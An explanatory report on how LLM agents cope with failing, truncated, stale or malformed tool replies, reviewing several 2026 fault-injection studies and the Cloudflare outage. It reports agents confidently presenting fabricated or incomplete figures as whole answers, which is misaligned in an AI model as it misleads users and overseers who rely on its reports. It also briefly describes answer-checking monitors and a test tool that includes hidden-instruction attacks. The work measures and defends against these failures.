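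The score is coarse when normal accuracy is low. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page lists an accuracy of 20.5% on τ-bench and a fault score of 1.00. With 26 tasks, that accuracy is about five solved tasks per run, so solving one more or one fewer would change the ratio by about 0.2. Capping the ratio at 1 also hides cases where an agent happened to do better under faults, which would have shown how much the results vary by chance.

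Before publishing the final version, the Princeton group closed three routes agents could use to get the correct GAIA answers, including copies online. An agent that can look up the answer hardly needs its other tools, so faults in them would barely lower its accuracy. The group also found that a missing software component had made agents fail every task with an Excel file. Nobody had injected this persistent fault, and it lowered the normal accuracy that the group used as a baseline for measuring the effect of injected faults.

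### How many faults reached the agents

The appendix to the paper prints pseudocode for the injector, a simplified version of the program. At each call, the injector draws a fault with a probability of 0.2. It does not pass the fault on at once. It first makes up to three recovery attempts of its own, which succeed with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. If one succeeds, the real tool runs and the agent receives a normal reply after a delay of a fraction of a second. The agent receives a fault only if all three attempts fail:

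0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

About 2.1% of calls therefore return a fault to the agent, roughly a tenth of the stated rate. Of these faults, 30% are timeouts, 25% server errors, 20% rate limits and 15% refused connections. Truncated, malformed and empty replies make up the remaining 10%, so an agent receives such a reply in about one of every 476 calls.

These percentages are calculated from the pseudocode. Rabanser and colleagues don't report them, and they hold only if the released code follows the same rule. There is some reason to doubt that it does, because Rabanser and colleagues write in the accompanying text that "the agent may retry", which suggests that the agent received every fault and did the retrying itself. In that case 20% of calls would have returned a fault, and scores near 1 would be impressive. The run logs could settle the question, since they should contain about 21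 faulty replies per 1,000 calls if the pseudocode is right and about 200 if the text is right.

If the pseudocode is correct, each call has a 97.9% chance of avoiding a fault, so an agent that makes ten calls per task has about an 81% chance (0.979^10) of receiving no fault during a task. An agent that gave up at every fault would still keep about 81% of its normal accuracy and score about 0.81. With five calls per task, it would score about 0.90. Even the worst response to faults would therefore score near the top of the apparent 0-to-1 scale in this test.

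A score of 0.95 or more may reflect some skill at recovery, particularly in tasks with many calls, but it is weak evidence of how well a system handles garbled or missing data. At ten calls per task, one pass through the 26 airline tasks would produce about five faults, and only about half of such passes would include a truncated, malformed or empty reply. The 0.62 on GAIA is hard to explain by the injected faults alone. If every fault had made its task fail, GPT-5.2 would have needed about 23 calls per task to score that low. It may have made that many calls, or the score may partly reflect chance or a difference between the pseudocode and the actual program.

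The contrast with rewording is also less surprising, because the researchers rephrased the instructions of every task in that test, while at ten calls per task a fault would have reached the agent in only about one task in five. A fairer comparison would use only the tasks in which a fault reached the agent.

Two other features make the test mild. The injector decides at random on each call whether to return a fault, so no service stays down for a whole task, and an agent that retries after a fault has a 97.9% chance of a normal reply. When the injector returns a fault, it never runs the real tool, so an agent on τ-bench cannot issue a refund, lose the confirmation and issue the refund again. The list of faults also doesn't include denied access, although the main text mentions authentication faults. The results therefore don't show how these agents would behave in a long outage or after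 a payment whose confirmation never arrived.

### Matching the recovery to the fault

Retrying suits brief faults, but does nothing for an expired password and little for an out-of-date record. In *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026) tested whether it helps to match the recovery to the fault. An orchestrator is the software that runs an agent's steps and handles its errors. Theirs infers the type of fault from signs such as a timeout or a missing field, then applies a recovery from a fixed list. After a timeout, it waits and retries or switches to an equivalent tool. It repairs badly formed requests, replaces outdated data with a fresh copy and checks contradictory data against another source. When it reaches its limit on recovery attempts, it reduces the service, hands the task over or stops.

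A test on 100 synthetic tasks compared this orchestrator with four others at six fault rates, from 0 to 50% per step. Across all the rates, targeted recovery completed 98.8% of tasks. Retrying alone completed 94.5%, starting again with a new plan 93.8%, and a fixed sequence with no recovery 70.1%. At the two highest fault rates, targeted recovery completed 97.3% and retrying alone 86.7%.

With one recovery attempt, targeted recovery completed 94.0% of tasks, compared with 85.3% for retrying and 88.2% for replanning. With five attempts, all three completed more than 99%, so choosing the right recovery method matters most when time or money limits the number of attempts. When Suresh Babu and Agrawal removed the part of the orchestrator that identifies the fault, success fell from 99.3% to 95.7%, which supports their explanation that the gain comes from fitting the recovery to the fault.

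Targeted recovery helped least when a service was unavailable. It succeeded in 75.3% of runs with at least one such fault, compared with 64.4% for retrying. If no equivalent service exists, a system cannot get the missing data even when it diagnoses the fault correctly. This suggests that the claims assistant would gain more from a second price supplier than from classifying its errors better.

These results come from favourable conditions. The same two researchers chose both the faults and the recoveries, so each fault had a suitable recovery available. The test also draws faults again on each attempt, which makes them easier to escape than in a real outage. Retrying alone succeeded in 73.1% of runs with out-of-date data, compared with 62.9% of runs with timeouts, although querying a real database again rarely returns newer records. The draw also depends on the recovery method, which is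 hard to reconcile with the statement that all the methods faced matched faults.

The main experiment used no live language model. Suresh Babu and Agrawal added a small test with one, running 15 tasks twice with each method. Retrying, replanning and targeted recovery each completed all 30 runs, so the test shows that the orchestrator works with a real model but not that it outperforms a plain retry.

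The researchers also tested tools that returned plausible but wrong results with no error. Orchestrators that did not check the content delivered a wrong answer in 13% to 18% of runs. Orchestrators with a checking step delivered no wrong answers, though only for the kinds of wrong result the researchers had built in. For faults that produced an error, the checking step made no difference to success and added about one call per task.

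Nearly all the tools in the main experiment looked something up or did a calculation, such as finding a policy or estimating a shipping cost. Repeating such a call does no damage, so the experiment included nothing like the doubled payment. Its results support retrying the claims assistant's price lookup after a timeout. The experiment with verified tool calls is a better guide for the payment. In that experiment, checking first and never retrying did at least as well as checking and then retrying.

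## Confident wrong answers built on incomplete or stale data

A database may report success even when it returns only five of a customer's eight past claims, or last year's price for a headlamp. Several experiments in 2026 measured how often agents give wrong answers based on replies like these.

### The RetryRealistic experiment

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tests agents in an environment called RetryRealistic. The agents have eight tools, including ones for reading files, running shell commands, querying a database and sending web requests. The files, access permissions and databases are real, but confined to an isolated directory that the software rebuilds for each run. When an agent tries to open a forbidden file, the operating system itself blocks it.

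Each of the 30 tasks requires at least two to seven tool calls, and has a known correct answer and an alternative way to reach it. The fault hits the first call that matches a target written into the task, so it occurs at the same point for every agent. There are nine types of fault. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases have a 50% chance of clearing on each retry. Denied permissions, missing logins, missing files, failed commands, malformed output and truncated data persist. For truncated data, which the researchers call "partial success", the tool reports success but returns only some of the rows. (In web replies, the injector changes the numbers instead.)

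The researchers tested agents built on four models and collected 2,100 runs with a planned fault. A separate model, Claude Opus 5.5, compared each final answer with the known one. It counted an answer as a fabrication if the answer asserted a wrong or unsupported value.

| Agent's model | Correct | Fabrication | Announced failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% |
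| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% |
| All four | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often, so a success rate alone would have hidden most of the difference between them.

The figures for announced failures include runs that ended with no answer, which may leave a user waiting without explanation. The researchers also ran every task with no fault present but did not report those results, so some of the wrong answers, especially from the smallest model, may be mistakes the models would have made anyway.

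The outcome also varied with the type of fault:

| Fault | Correct | Fabrication | Announced failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Denied permission | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Missing login | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Locked database | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

The 38.3% fabrication rate for truncated data probably understates the danger because it includes runs in which no data was degraded. There were 124 fabrications in 324 runs, but in 17 of the 324 the agent never made the targeted call, and in another 84 the reply contained nothing the injector could cut or change. If all 124 fabrications occurred in the other 223 runs, the rate with degraded data was about 56%.

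Kaynar and colleagues conclude that how an agent fails depends more on the type of fault than on the model. They calculate that the type of fault explains 6.1% of the variance in fabrication and the model explains 3.8%. These figures support the ranking, but about 90% of the variance comes from other causes, such as differences between tasks, combinations of model and fault, and chance.

The rate of announced failure after a denied permission was high partly because the test barred agents from changing permissions themselves. When the researchers lifted that rule, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers on these tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. Unlocking a file counts as recovery in a test directory, but at an insurer it could be harmful, because somebody may have restricted the file for a good reason.

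### Changing only the returned content

Truncated data and denied permissions can differ in more than their content, such as in the tools and tasks they affect. To isolate the effect of content, Kaynar and colleagues varied only the reply in 27 tasks, keeping the tool and the timing and persistence of the fault the same. Fabrication occurred in 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with a valid but empty reply, and 16.0% with an explicit denial.

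Correct answers accounted for most of that difference. Agents answered correctly in 60.5% of runs after a denial and 42.0% after partial data, while the share of runs in which they announced a failure hardly changed (23.5% and 22.8%). Every task had an alternative route to the answer, so the most likely explanation is that a denial prompted agents to look for it. The difference in fabrication was large for DeepSeek-V4 (25% after partial data and 0% after a denial) but small for the smallest Llama model (37% and 33%).

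A truncated reply is dangerous mainly when the part that arrives looks like a whole answer. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked for single values, such as an account balance, and made the tool's reply unusable. In their main test, they told Gemini 2.5 Flash to base its answer on the value returned by the tool. They counted an answer as dishonest if it asserted a value that the reply could not support or gave a false reason for withholding one. When the reply was cut off before the requested value, only 3.5% of answers were dishonest, because the value was visibly missing. When the word "REDACTED" replaced the value, the rate was 45.3%, mostly because the model passed on or invented something to fill the field. When the tool reported an error or a timeout, the rate was zero.

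### Silent ingestion

Kaynar and colleagues propose a mechanism they call silent ingestion, in which the agent accepts faulty data when it first arrives, without retrying the call or mentioning a problem, and bases its answer on it. The researchers contrast this with the idea that agents fabricate under pressure, after many failed retries.

Their evidence is that, under persistent faults, agents that retried a visibly failing call at most once fabricated in 20.7% of runs, while those that retried at least three times did so in 7.0%. This comparison is weaker than it looks because a truncated reply never visibly fails, so runs with truncated data mostly fall into the low-retry group whether or not the agent suspected a problem. The researchers therefore also counted how often agents repeated calls that had returned truncated or malformed data. Agents repeated the call at most once in 554 of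 609 such runs, and they fabricated in 27.8% of those 554. This is consistent with silent ingestion but does not show what the agents had detected.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured detection more directly by running six models on 24 multi-step tasks, with one fault injected per run. Some faults returned an error message, while others silently corrupted the reply, for instance by changing a number by 20% to 60% or dropping an item from a list. A judging model, not told whether there had been a fault, classified whether the agent's next message treated the reply as a problem. Agents did so in 91.3% of runs with an error message and 58.8% of runs with a corrupted value. They also did so in 26.8% of runs with no fault, so some of the apparent detections may have been chance.

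### A total computed from half the rows

In one RetryRealistic run, an agent reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00" when the correct total was $48,750. A truncated read had returned only half of the rows, and the agent added those up. The individual amounts below are invented to fit those totals.

Suppose the table holds six orders, worth $12,000, $11,000, $9,000, $7,000, $5,750 and $4,000. The tool returns the first three and reports success. The agent adds them correctly and gets $32,000. Calling this "fabrication" is slightly misleading, since the agent invented nothing and its only unsupported claim is that the total covers all the orders in the table.

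Kaynar and colleagues tried to catch wrong answers with a monitor that combines a second, stronger language model with ordinary code. Once an error appears, the model reviews each of the agent's steps and can send it a correction. Before the agent submits its final answer, the code looks for the answer's main figures in the tools' replies and recalculates sums, averages and counts from the retrieved rows. The model then checks that the answer addresses the original question. If a check fails, the agent can revise its answer once.

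In the revenue example, the code would add $12,000, $11,000 and $9,000, get $32,000 and approve the answer. If another company really had only those three orders, its database would return the same three rows and $32,000 would be correct. Any check that uses only the reply and the answer can't distinguish the two cases, so it must accept both answers or reject both. To reject only the wrong one, it needs information from outside the reply.

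The results match this reasoning. Across all faults, the monitor reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. On truncated data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. With just the code checks, fabrication was 40.7%, no better than without the monitor. In 224 of the 324 runs assigned truncated data, the monitor never acted, because it starts only after an error.

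The monitor also had drawbacks. Step-by-step supervision added an average of 6.4 model calls per run, and Claude Haiku 4.5's share of correct answers was 5.7 percentage points lower with the monitor. An earlier version only asked the model whether an answer was fabricated. It rejected 118 answers, of which 46 were wrong and 39 were correct.

### Honesty instructions and written reasoning

Telling the agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7%. The instruction helped most with visible errors, such as a denied permission, where fabrication fell from about 15% to 6%. On truncated data, fabrication went from 38% to 40%, which is to be expected, since an agent cannot report missing data it has not detected.

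Making the agents choose actions without first writing out their reasoning had a larger effect, raising fabrication from 17.3% to 25.6%, and to 52% on truncated data. Correct answers stayed at about 45%, so the extra fabrications came from cases where the agents would otherwise have reported failure. Kaynar and colleagues infer that writing out its reasoning gives an agent a chance to notice that a result looks incomplete.

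Kraishan's results complicate this. He compared three reasoning models, which generate a long stretch of reasoning before they act, with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models were 9.3 percentage points less likely to treat faulty replies as problems, although they changed their next action more often. The two groups recovered about equally well.

The studies differ in ways that could explain this. Kaynar and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in the same agents, whereas Kraishan mostly compared separately trained models. He also measured detection from the agent's messages, so a reasoning model that identified a fault and changed its plan without mentioning the fault would be counted as missing it. Kaynar and colleagues' results are therefore better evidence about the effect of written reasoning. Kraishan's results are still a reason not to assume that a model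 sold for its reasoning will report faults more often.

### Checks that use outside information

Several established checks could have caught the missing orders:

| Check | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Row count from a separate query | Six rows exist but only three arrived | Changed values, or a count taken from the same incomplete copy |
| Checksum, a short code the source computes from the complete data | Missing or changed rows | Errors already present when the source computed it |
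| Completeness flag or end marker | A reply that the service knows it cut short | A cut that happened before the service read the data |
| Timestamp | Data older than the permitted age | Missing rows in a recent copy |

Ordinary code can make these comparisons before the language model receives the data. If the count is six but only three rows arrive, the code can replace the partial result with an error. The experiment that varied only the reply suggests this would help, since agents fabricated less than half as often after an explicit denial as after partial data.

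*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) examined 15 public research databases that software can query. Eleven of them answered at least one plausible but mistaken request with a wrong result and no warning. Most ignored a misnamed filter and counted every record, which in the worst case made the count 691 times too large. Some returned fewer records per page than requested, also without warning.

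Their main check tests whether the counts from separate queries add up to the total. Suppose the insurer has 40 claims from 2025, of which 8 are for broken glass. A working database returns 8 claims for glass, 32 for everything else and 40 in total. If the database ignores the filter for the type of damage, it returns 40 for both glass and everything else, which add up to 80 instead of 40. The check needs two extra queries but no knowledge of the correct answer. It can't detect every fault. If half the claims are missing from the database, it might return 4, 16 and 20, which still add up.

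Dip and colleagues then tested ways of responding to a failed check. With no protection, seven open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) gave wrong counts in 74.0% of runs with a silent fault. Adding a warning to the suspect result reduced the rate only to 70.1%. When the instructions also allowed the answer "cannot be determined", the rate fell to 18.2%, although it ranged from 0% to 59% between models. When the software withheld the suspect number, the rate fell to 1.7%. Allowing models to abstain had almost no effect when there was no check (73.3%).

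Silent ingestion therefore explains only part of the problem. Even when agents received evidence that a number was wrong, they often reported the number anyway, sometimes while mentioning the warning. They needed both the evidence and an acceptable alternative to giving a number. Sethi and colleagues found something similar when they required the model to write a line declaring whether retrieval had succeeded or failed before it answered. Dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. But every reply the model received in their test was unusable, so the test did not measure how often the same instruction would make a model reject good data.

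When a system withholds suspect numbers, it mostly reports failures where it would otherwise have given wrong answers. When a quarter of tasks had a fault, Dip and colleagues' system answered 67% of them and got 3.3% of those answers wrong, compared with 24.6% for an unprotected agent. For the claims assistant, this would mean sending more cases to claims handlers.

### Stale data and AgentCheck

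Stale data were once correct but no longer are. A repair price that is wrong only because it is a month old still has the right format, and the file it comes from may have the correct row count and checksum.

Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, presented an open-source tool that tests agents with stale data and other faults by recording and replaying tool replies. It works in up to three runs:

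1. In the clean run, the agent uses its real tools and AgentCheck records every reply.
2. In the faulted run, AgentCheck replays those replies but alters one of them. If the agent then makes a call that was not in the recording, the call goes to the real tool.
3. In an optional third run, the developer adds a possible fix and AgentCheck injects the same fault again.

Holding the other replies constant makes it easier to attribute a change in behaviour to the fault, and to tell whether the fix worked.

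Mazumder and Lia tested five agents on 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 fault types. The best agent, using DeepSeek, passed 105 and the weakest, using Llama, passed 77. Four of the fault types are attacks, such as instructions hidden in a reply. On the other 80 scenarios, the DeepSeek agent passed 68 and the Llama agent passed 39. Together, the five agents passed 184 of 200 tests of tool failures such as timeouts, error codes and denied access, but only 95 of 200 tests of stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data. On stale data alone, they passed 25 of 50.

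In one scenario, agents had to give India's current population. AgentCheck replaced the current figure of about 1.43 billion with the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion but left the year in the reply. Three agents presented the old number as current. DeepSeek noted that the census was out of date and added a United Nations estimate for 2024, and GPT-4.1 mini gave a 2024 figure.

Mazumder and Lia then tried several fixes on the Llama agent. With automatic retries, it passed ten out of ten timeout scenarios, up from three. On stale data, it passed four scenarios with no fix and three or four with each fix. Retrying after an error cannot help here because a stale reply produces no error.

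AgentCheck makes retries look somewhat better than they are. It alters only one call, so a retry succeeds even when the fault is a denied permission, which retrying would rarely solve in practice. Retries raised the passes for that fault from three to all ten. Small differences also mean little because each fault has only ten scenarios. The same agent with no fix passed five denied-permission scenarios in the main comparison but three in the test of fixes.

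A timestamp check needs the date when the information was true. If a cache (a stored copy kept for speed) records only when it last copied a price, an old price can look new. The check also needs a maximum age, which depends on the use. Last year's population figure may be acceptable, but last year's repair price probably is not. The insurer has to set that limit, because neither the language model nor the database can determine how much price error the insurer will tolerate.

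### Why the Princeton scores were so high

Rabanser and colleagues found that most agents kept nearly all their normal accuracy under injected faults. GPT-5.5, for example, has a fault score of 1.00 on the airline tasks, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. In RetryRealistic, agents gave correct answers in only 19% to 68% of runs. The two tests differ enough that both results can be right.

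| | Rabanser and colleagues | Kaynar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fault mix | 90% visible errors, 10% truncated, malformed or empty replies | Nine types, with truncated data assigned to 15% of runs |
| Exposure | About 2.1% of calls, if the published pseudocode is correct | 94% of runs |
| Persistence | A new random draw at each call | Six of the nine types never clear |
| Grading | Accuracy under faults divided by normal accuracy | Shares of correct answers, fabrications and announced failures |
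| Models | 15, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | Two Llama 3.1 models, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 |

Differences in the types of faults and how often agents encountered them probably explain much of the gap. At ten calls per task, only about one Princeton task in 50 would have included a truncated, malformed or empty reply. An agent that gave a wrong answer every time this happened would still keep about 98% of its normal accuracy. If the pseudocode is wrong and every fault reached the agent, about 18% of tasks would have included such a reply, still far below the exposure in RetryRealistic.

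The grading method can also hide silent faults. In the airline tasks only the booking database counts, so an agent can tell a customer the wrong refund and still pass if it books the right one. In Kraishan's results, 60.4% of runs with a silently corrupted reply ended in the same state as a fault-free run, close to the 63.3% rate at which two fault-free runs matched each other. Yet agents raised no problem in 41% of the corrupted runs. GAIA grades the answer itself, so this explanation does not apply there.

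Princeton's score also excludes mistakes an agent would make even without faults, while RetryRealistic counts them. The two studies have no models in common, so the effect of stronger models cannot be separated from these differences in design.

For the claims assistant, RetryRealistic is the better guide to what might happen with an incomplete list of past claims.

### Tests of stronger models

RetryRealistic did not test the strongest models of late 2026 as agents. Other studies have tested models closer to that level, though on different tasks.

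*AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) injected mostly visible faults, such as rate limits and server errors, into tasks on GitLab, a platform for managing software projects. In its later experiments, GPT-6.1 Sol and a Claude model completed every observed case in which recovery was possible, even without recovery advice. The instructions supplied the text the agents had to enter, so they had little occasion to make up a value from incomplete data.

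Dip and colleagues ran three OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, on their counting tasks. With no protection, the three gave wrong counts in 70.2% of runs with a silent fault, close to the 74.0% for the open-weight models. Withholding numbers that failed the check reduced the OpenAI models' rate to 0.5%. The researchers deliberately made the test hard. The database returned only a count and repeated the same wrong count on every call, so an agent could discover the fault only by sending further queries and comparing the results. The researchers ran these models on a company's internal platform and cannot release the logs, which makes the figures difficult for others to check.

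*ArrivalBench* (2026) tested whether models can write data-processing programs that handle records arriving late, twice or out of order. Programs by Claude Opus 5 were silently wrong in 16.7% of cases and those by GPT-5.6 Sol in 7.0%. A one-paragraph warning about these hazards reduced both rates to zero, although with such small samples the true rates could be as high as 7.5%. With the same warning, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 was still silently wrong in 35.1% of cases.

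For Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-sized model, the warning reduced silent failures from 48.2% to 10.5% but raised crashes from 9.0% to 37.0%, mostly because the programs now stopped when they found duplicate records. The total failure rate fell only from 51% to 44%. This can still be a large improvement if someone responds to the crashes, because a stopped program is much easier to notice than a wrong total. But the warning listed the same hazards that the test contained, so it may help less against faults it doesn't mention.

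## Malformed inputs and changed formats

A reply can be on time, complete and up to date, and still mislead the system because of its format. Testers need to distinguish four cases, because a check that catches one can miss another.

| Case | Example in the claims assistant | What a format check does |
|---|---|---|
| The input breaks the declared format | A price record has no closing bracket | Rejects it |
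| The input is valid but unusual | A customer's surname is a single letter | Accepts it, unless the rule is too narrow |
| The form is valid but the meaning is wrong | A garage writes 03/04/2026 for 3 April, and the assistant records 4 March | Accepts it |
| The format changes upstream without notice | The price service renames a field, or starts sending cents instead of dollars | Rejects the new name but accepts the cents |

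An upstream change can produce either a broken record or a valid record with the wrong meaning. For example, switching prices to cents is more dangerous than renaming a field, because it makes every price a hundred times too large without causing an error.

### Parsers, neural networks and language models

A parser is code that converts text into structured data. A parser for JSON, a common text format for exchanging records, follows fixed rules about where brackets, quotation marks and commas can appear. If the text breaks a rule, a conventional parser stops and reports an error. Others are designed to skip whatever they cannot read.

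An image classifier has no such rules. Software first converts the photograph into an array of numbers, for instance 224 rows by 224 columns with three colour values at each point. The neural network multiplies and adds these numbers through many layers and produces one score for each damage grade. A final step called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

share of grade i = e^(score of i) / (sum of e^(score) over all grades)

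If a classifier scores light, moderate and severe damage at 2, 1 and 0, the softmax function converts those scores to shares of 67%, 24% and 9%. Any input array of ordinary numbers with the right shape, even random noise, produces shares that add up to 100%. If a software update swaps an image's red and blue values, the array keeps its shape and the classifier still returns a grade.

A language model also accepts almost any text. If a record is missing a bracket, the model will often continue as if the bracket were there. This tolerance is useful, but the model is guessing how the record should be read, and its output usually doesn't show that.

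### One price and three checks

Suppose the insurer starts covering cars in Germany, and a supplier there lists a headlamp at "1.250,00". Germans use a full stop to separate thousands and a comma to mark decimals, so the price is one thousand two hundred and fifty euros. The repair-price service passes the text on unchanged.

The result may depend on which function converts the text to a number. Python's `float` rejects this text with an error, but JavaScript's `parseFloat` stops at the comma and returns 1.25. With that value, the assistant adds €300 for labour and offers €301.25 instead of €1,550. That total is plausible for light damage, and a price of €1.25 is plausible in a catalogue that also lists plastic clips.

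A schema check compares a record with a written description of its fields and their types. It catches the error if it runs before the conversion and requires the price to be a number, or text with a full stop before the decimals. If the schema allows any text in the price field, or if the check runs after the conversion, the price passes the check.

A range check tests whether a value lies between set limits. If the limits for the whole catalogue are €0.50 and €20,000, a headlamp wrongly priced at €1.25 passes the check. Separate limits for headlamps, such as €150 and €3,000, would catch the error. But narrow limits need more upkeep, and these would also reject the correct price of a €3,400 headlamp for a rare sports car.

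A cross-check compares the value with other information, such as the total on the supplier's invoice. Whether this works depends on the other amounts:

| Invoice | Amounts as printed | Sum of the parts as read | Total as read | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlamp and mirror | 1.250,00 + 380,00 = 1.630,00 | 1.25 + 380 = 381.25 | 1.63 | Caught |
| Headlamp and door | 1.250,00 + 2.400,00 = 3.650,00 | 1.25 + 2.40 = 3.65 | 3.65 | Missed |

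The lenient parser shrinks only amounts of 1,000 or more. It leaves the mirror's price unchanged, so the items on that invoice no longer add up to the total. On the other invoice, it shrinks every amount by the same factor, so the sum still works. Comparing the headlamp's price with last month's price of €1,210 catches the error on both invoices, provided that the older figure did not pass through the same parser.

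A language model would probably read the price correctly here, because prices in German format are common in training data. But if the supplier leaves out the decimals and writes "1.250", the text alone does not show whether the price is €1,250 or €1.25. The surest remedy is for the supplier to send a whole number of cents with a currency code.

### Fuzzing, boundary cases and metamorphic tests

Fuzzing means feeding a program large amounts of random or randomly altered input and watching for crashes. The idea came from a storm in the late 1980s, when Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, was working over a telephone line. Noise on the line added stray characters that crashed ordinary Unix programs. Miller, Fredriksen and So then tested such programs systematically and reported in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (1990) that random characters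 crashed between 25% and 33% of the utility programs on every version of Unix they tried.

Random text rarely gets past a system's first format check. To reach the code behind that check, a tester can start from a valid record and damage it slightly, for example by deleting a bracket, repeating a field or replacing a price with an empty string. This works well for testing the ordinary code around a model but reveals less about the model itself, which can give a wrong answer without crashing. An image classifier, for example, might grade random noise as light damage.

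Boundary cases are inputs at or near a limit. If the claims assistant accepts up to 20 photographs, a tester sends 0, 19, 20 and 21. Programmers often make mistakes at these limits, for instance by writing "less than" where they meant "at most".

A metamorphic test changes the form of an input but not its meaning, and checks that the system gives the same answer. The test passes if f(T(x)) = f(x), where f is the system, x the input and T the change. T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed the method in 1998 for programs whose correct output is hard to work out. For example, a tester could give the assistant the same headlamp price as "1.250,00" and as "1250.00". If the assistant's offers differ, at least one is wrong, and the tester can tell this without knowing the right offer. The test misses errors that affect both versions equally.

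Agents complicate the comparison because they can behave differently on identical inputs, as Kraishan found in pairs of fault-free runs. A tester therefore also has to repeat the unchanged input and count only the disagreement beyond what occurs between those repeats.

### The oversized file at Cloudflare

An unannounced upstream change caused Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 by adding duplicate rows to the bot-detection model's feature file, which made the file too long. A format check on each row would probably have passed the duplicates, but a check for repeated features would have caught them.

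According to Cloudflare's post-mortem, the software limits the file to 200 features because it reserves memory for them in advance. The check on this limit worked as intended, returning an error when the file exceeded it. But the newer version of the company's proxy, the program that passes requests between visitors and websites, had no code to handle the error, so it crashed and caused the outage.

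The older proxy kept running with every bot score at zero. Rules that block low scores treat a zero caused by a fault like a low score calculated by the model, so the failure was silent for customers with such rules. Customers who did not use the scores noticed nothing. At 13:05, while still looking for the cause, engineers moved two internal services to the older proxy, which reduced the impact even though that proxy had the same fault.

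Neither version went back to the last working file, so engineers had to restore it by hand. An automatic fallback would probably have prevented most of the damage. Bot detection would have been slightly outdated, since the company normally refreshes the file every few minutes to keep up with new bots.

A boundary test with files of 199, 200 and 201 features could have revealed both the crash and the zero scores beforehand. Cloudflare said it would review how the proxy's modules respond to errors and add more switches for turning features off across its network.

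### Renamed fields and reworded requests

The Princeton reliability study included two tests that were in effect metamorphic. In the first, Rabanser and colleagues changed the format of the data and tools. On the airline tasks, they renamed the field `flight_number` to `flightNumber`, changed "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM" and wrapped each reply in an extra outer layer. On GAIA, they rewrote dates, changed capitalization and added filler such as "Thank you". Most models kept nearly all their normal accuracy, scoring close to 1 on the airline tasks and high on GAIA.

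These changes were easy to follow. The agents received the new parameter names in the tool descriptions. The replies contained the same facts in readable form, and the examples include no change of unit or currency. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test reorganised databases, new versions of a service or shifting document layouts.

In the other test, GPT-4o wrote five rewordings of every task, imitating casual users with typing errors, abbreviations and sentence fragments. The models differed widely. Most of the leading ones lost little performance on the airline tasks, but several lost a lot on GAIA. The researchers suggest that an airline request leads to only a few possible actions, so a slight misreading often does no harm, while on GAIA it can lead an agent to run a completely different web search.

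A metamorphic test is fair only if the meaning stays the same, and one of the printed examples fails this condition. The original question asks for the population of the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower, according to "the most recent census data available". One rewording names Paris, so the model no longer has to identify the city, and asks for "recent census data", which need not be the most recent. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from faulty rewordings. The differences between models are more trustworthy, because the researchers generated the rewordings once and reused them across models.

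### Restructured tools and false descriptions

Larger changes to an agent's tools do more damage. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, wrote up to 32 versions of the same set of tools. All versions allowed the same actions and were tested on the same 2,748 tasks. Across eleven models, success rates ranged from 0% to 97% depending on the version.

Reordering the values in a call or removing the tools' descriptions made little difference to the nine open-weight models. Renaming tools hurt mainly the smallest one, and only when the new names were meaningless. Merging all the tools for a subject area into one lowered success by a median of 19 percentage points. The results for Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, show how much the structure can matter:

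| Version of the tools | Success of Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|
| Original | 77% |
| Tool names with an added prefix | 70% |
| All tools in a subject area merged into one | 36% |
| Each action split into opening, filling in and confirming a transaction | 28% |
| Agent must first ask which operations exist | 7% |

Newer models did better, but the scores of GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash still varied by 32 points between versions, and prefixed tool names were among the changes they handled poorly. This qualifies the Princeton result, because an agent that can handle `flightNumber` may still fail after a supplier reorganises its service.

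After a merger, some models chose the right action but kept calling the old tool name. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) gives similar examples of models trained on one set of tools calling a tool by its former name. The simulator rejected such calls, so the failures were visible. When agents had to ask which operations existed, they more often sent wrong values in a valid call, which caused no error.

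The models in these tests received accurate descriptions of their tools. When a service changes without notice, its description no longer matches how it works. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) included this case among 12 kinds of alteration. Each kind removed information, added irrelevant material or inserted errors in one of four places: the user's request, the written procedures, the context from earlier steps or the tool descriptions. Ten models each attempted 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, once unchanged and once with each kind of alteration.

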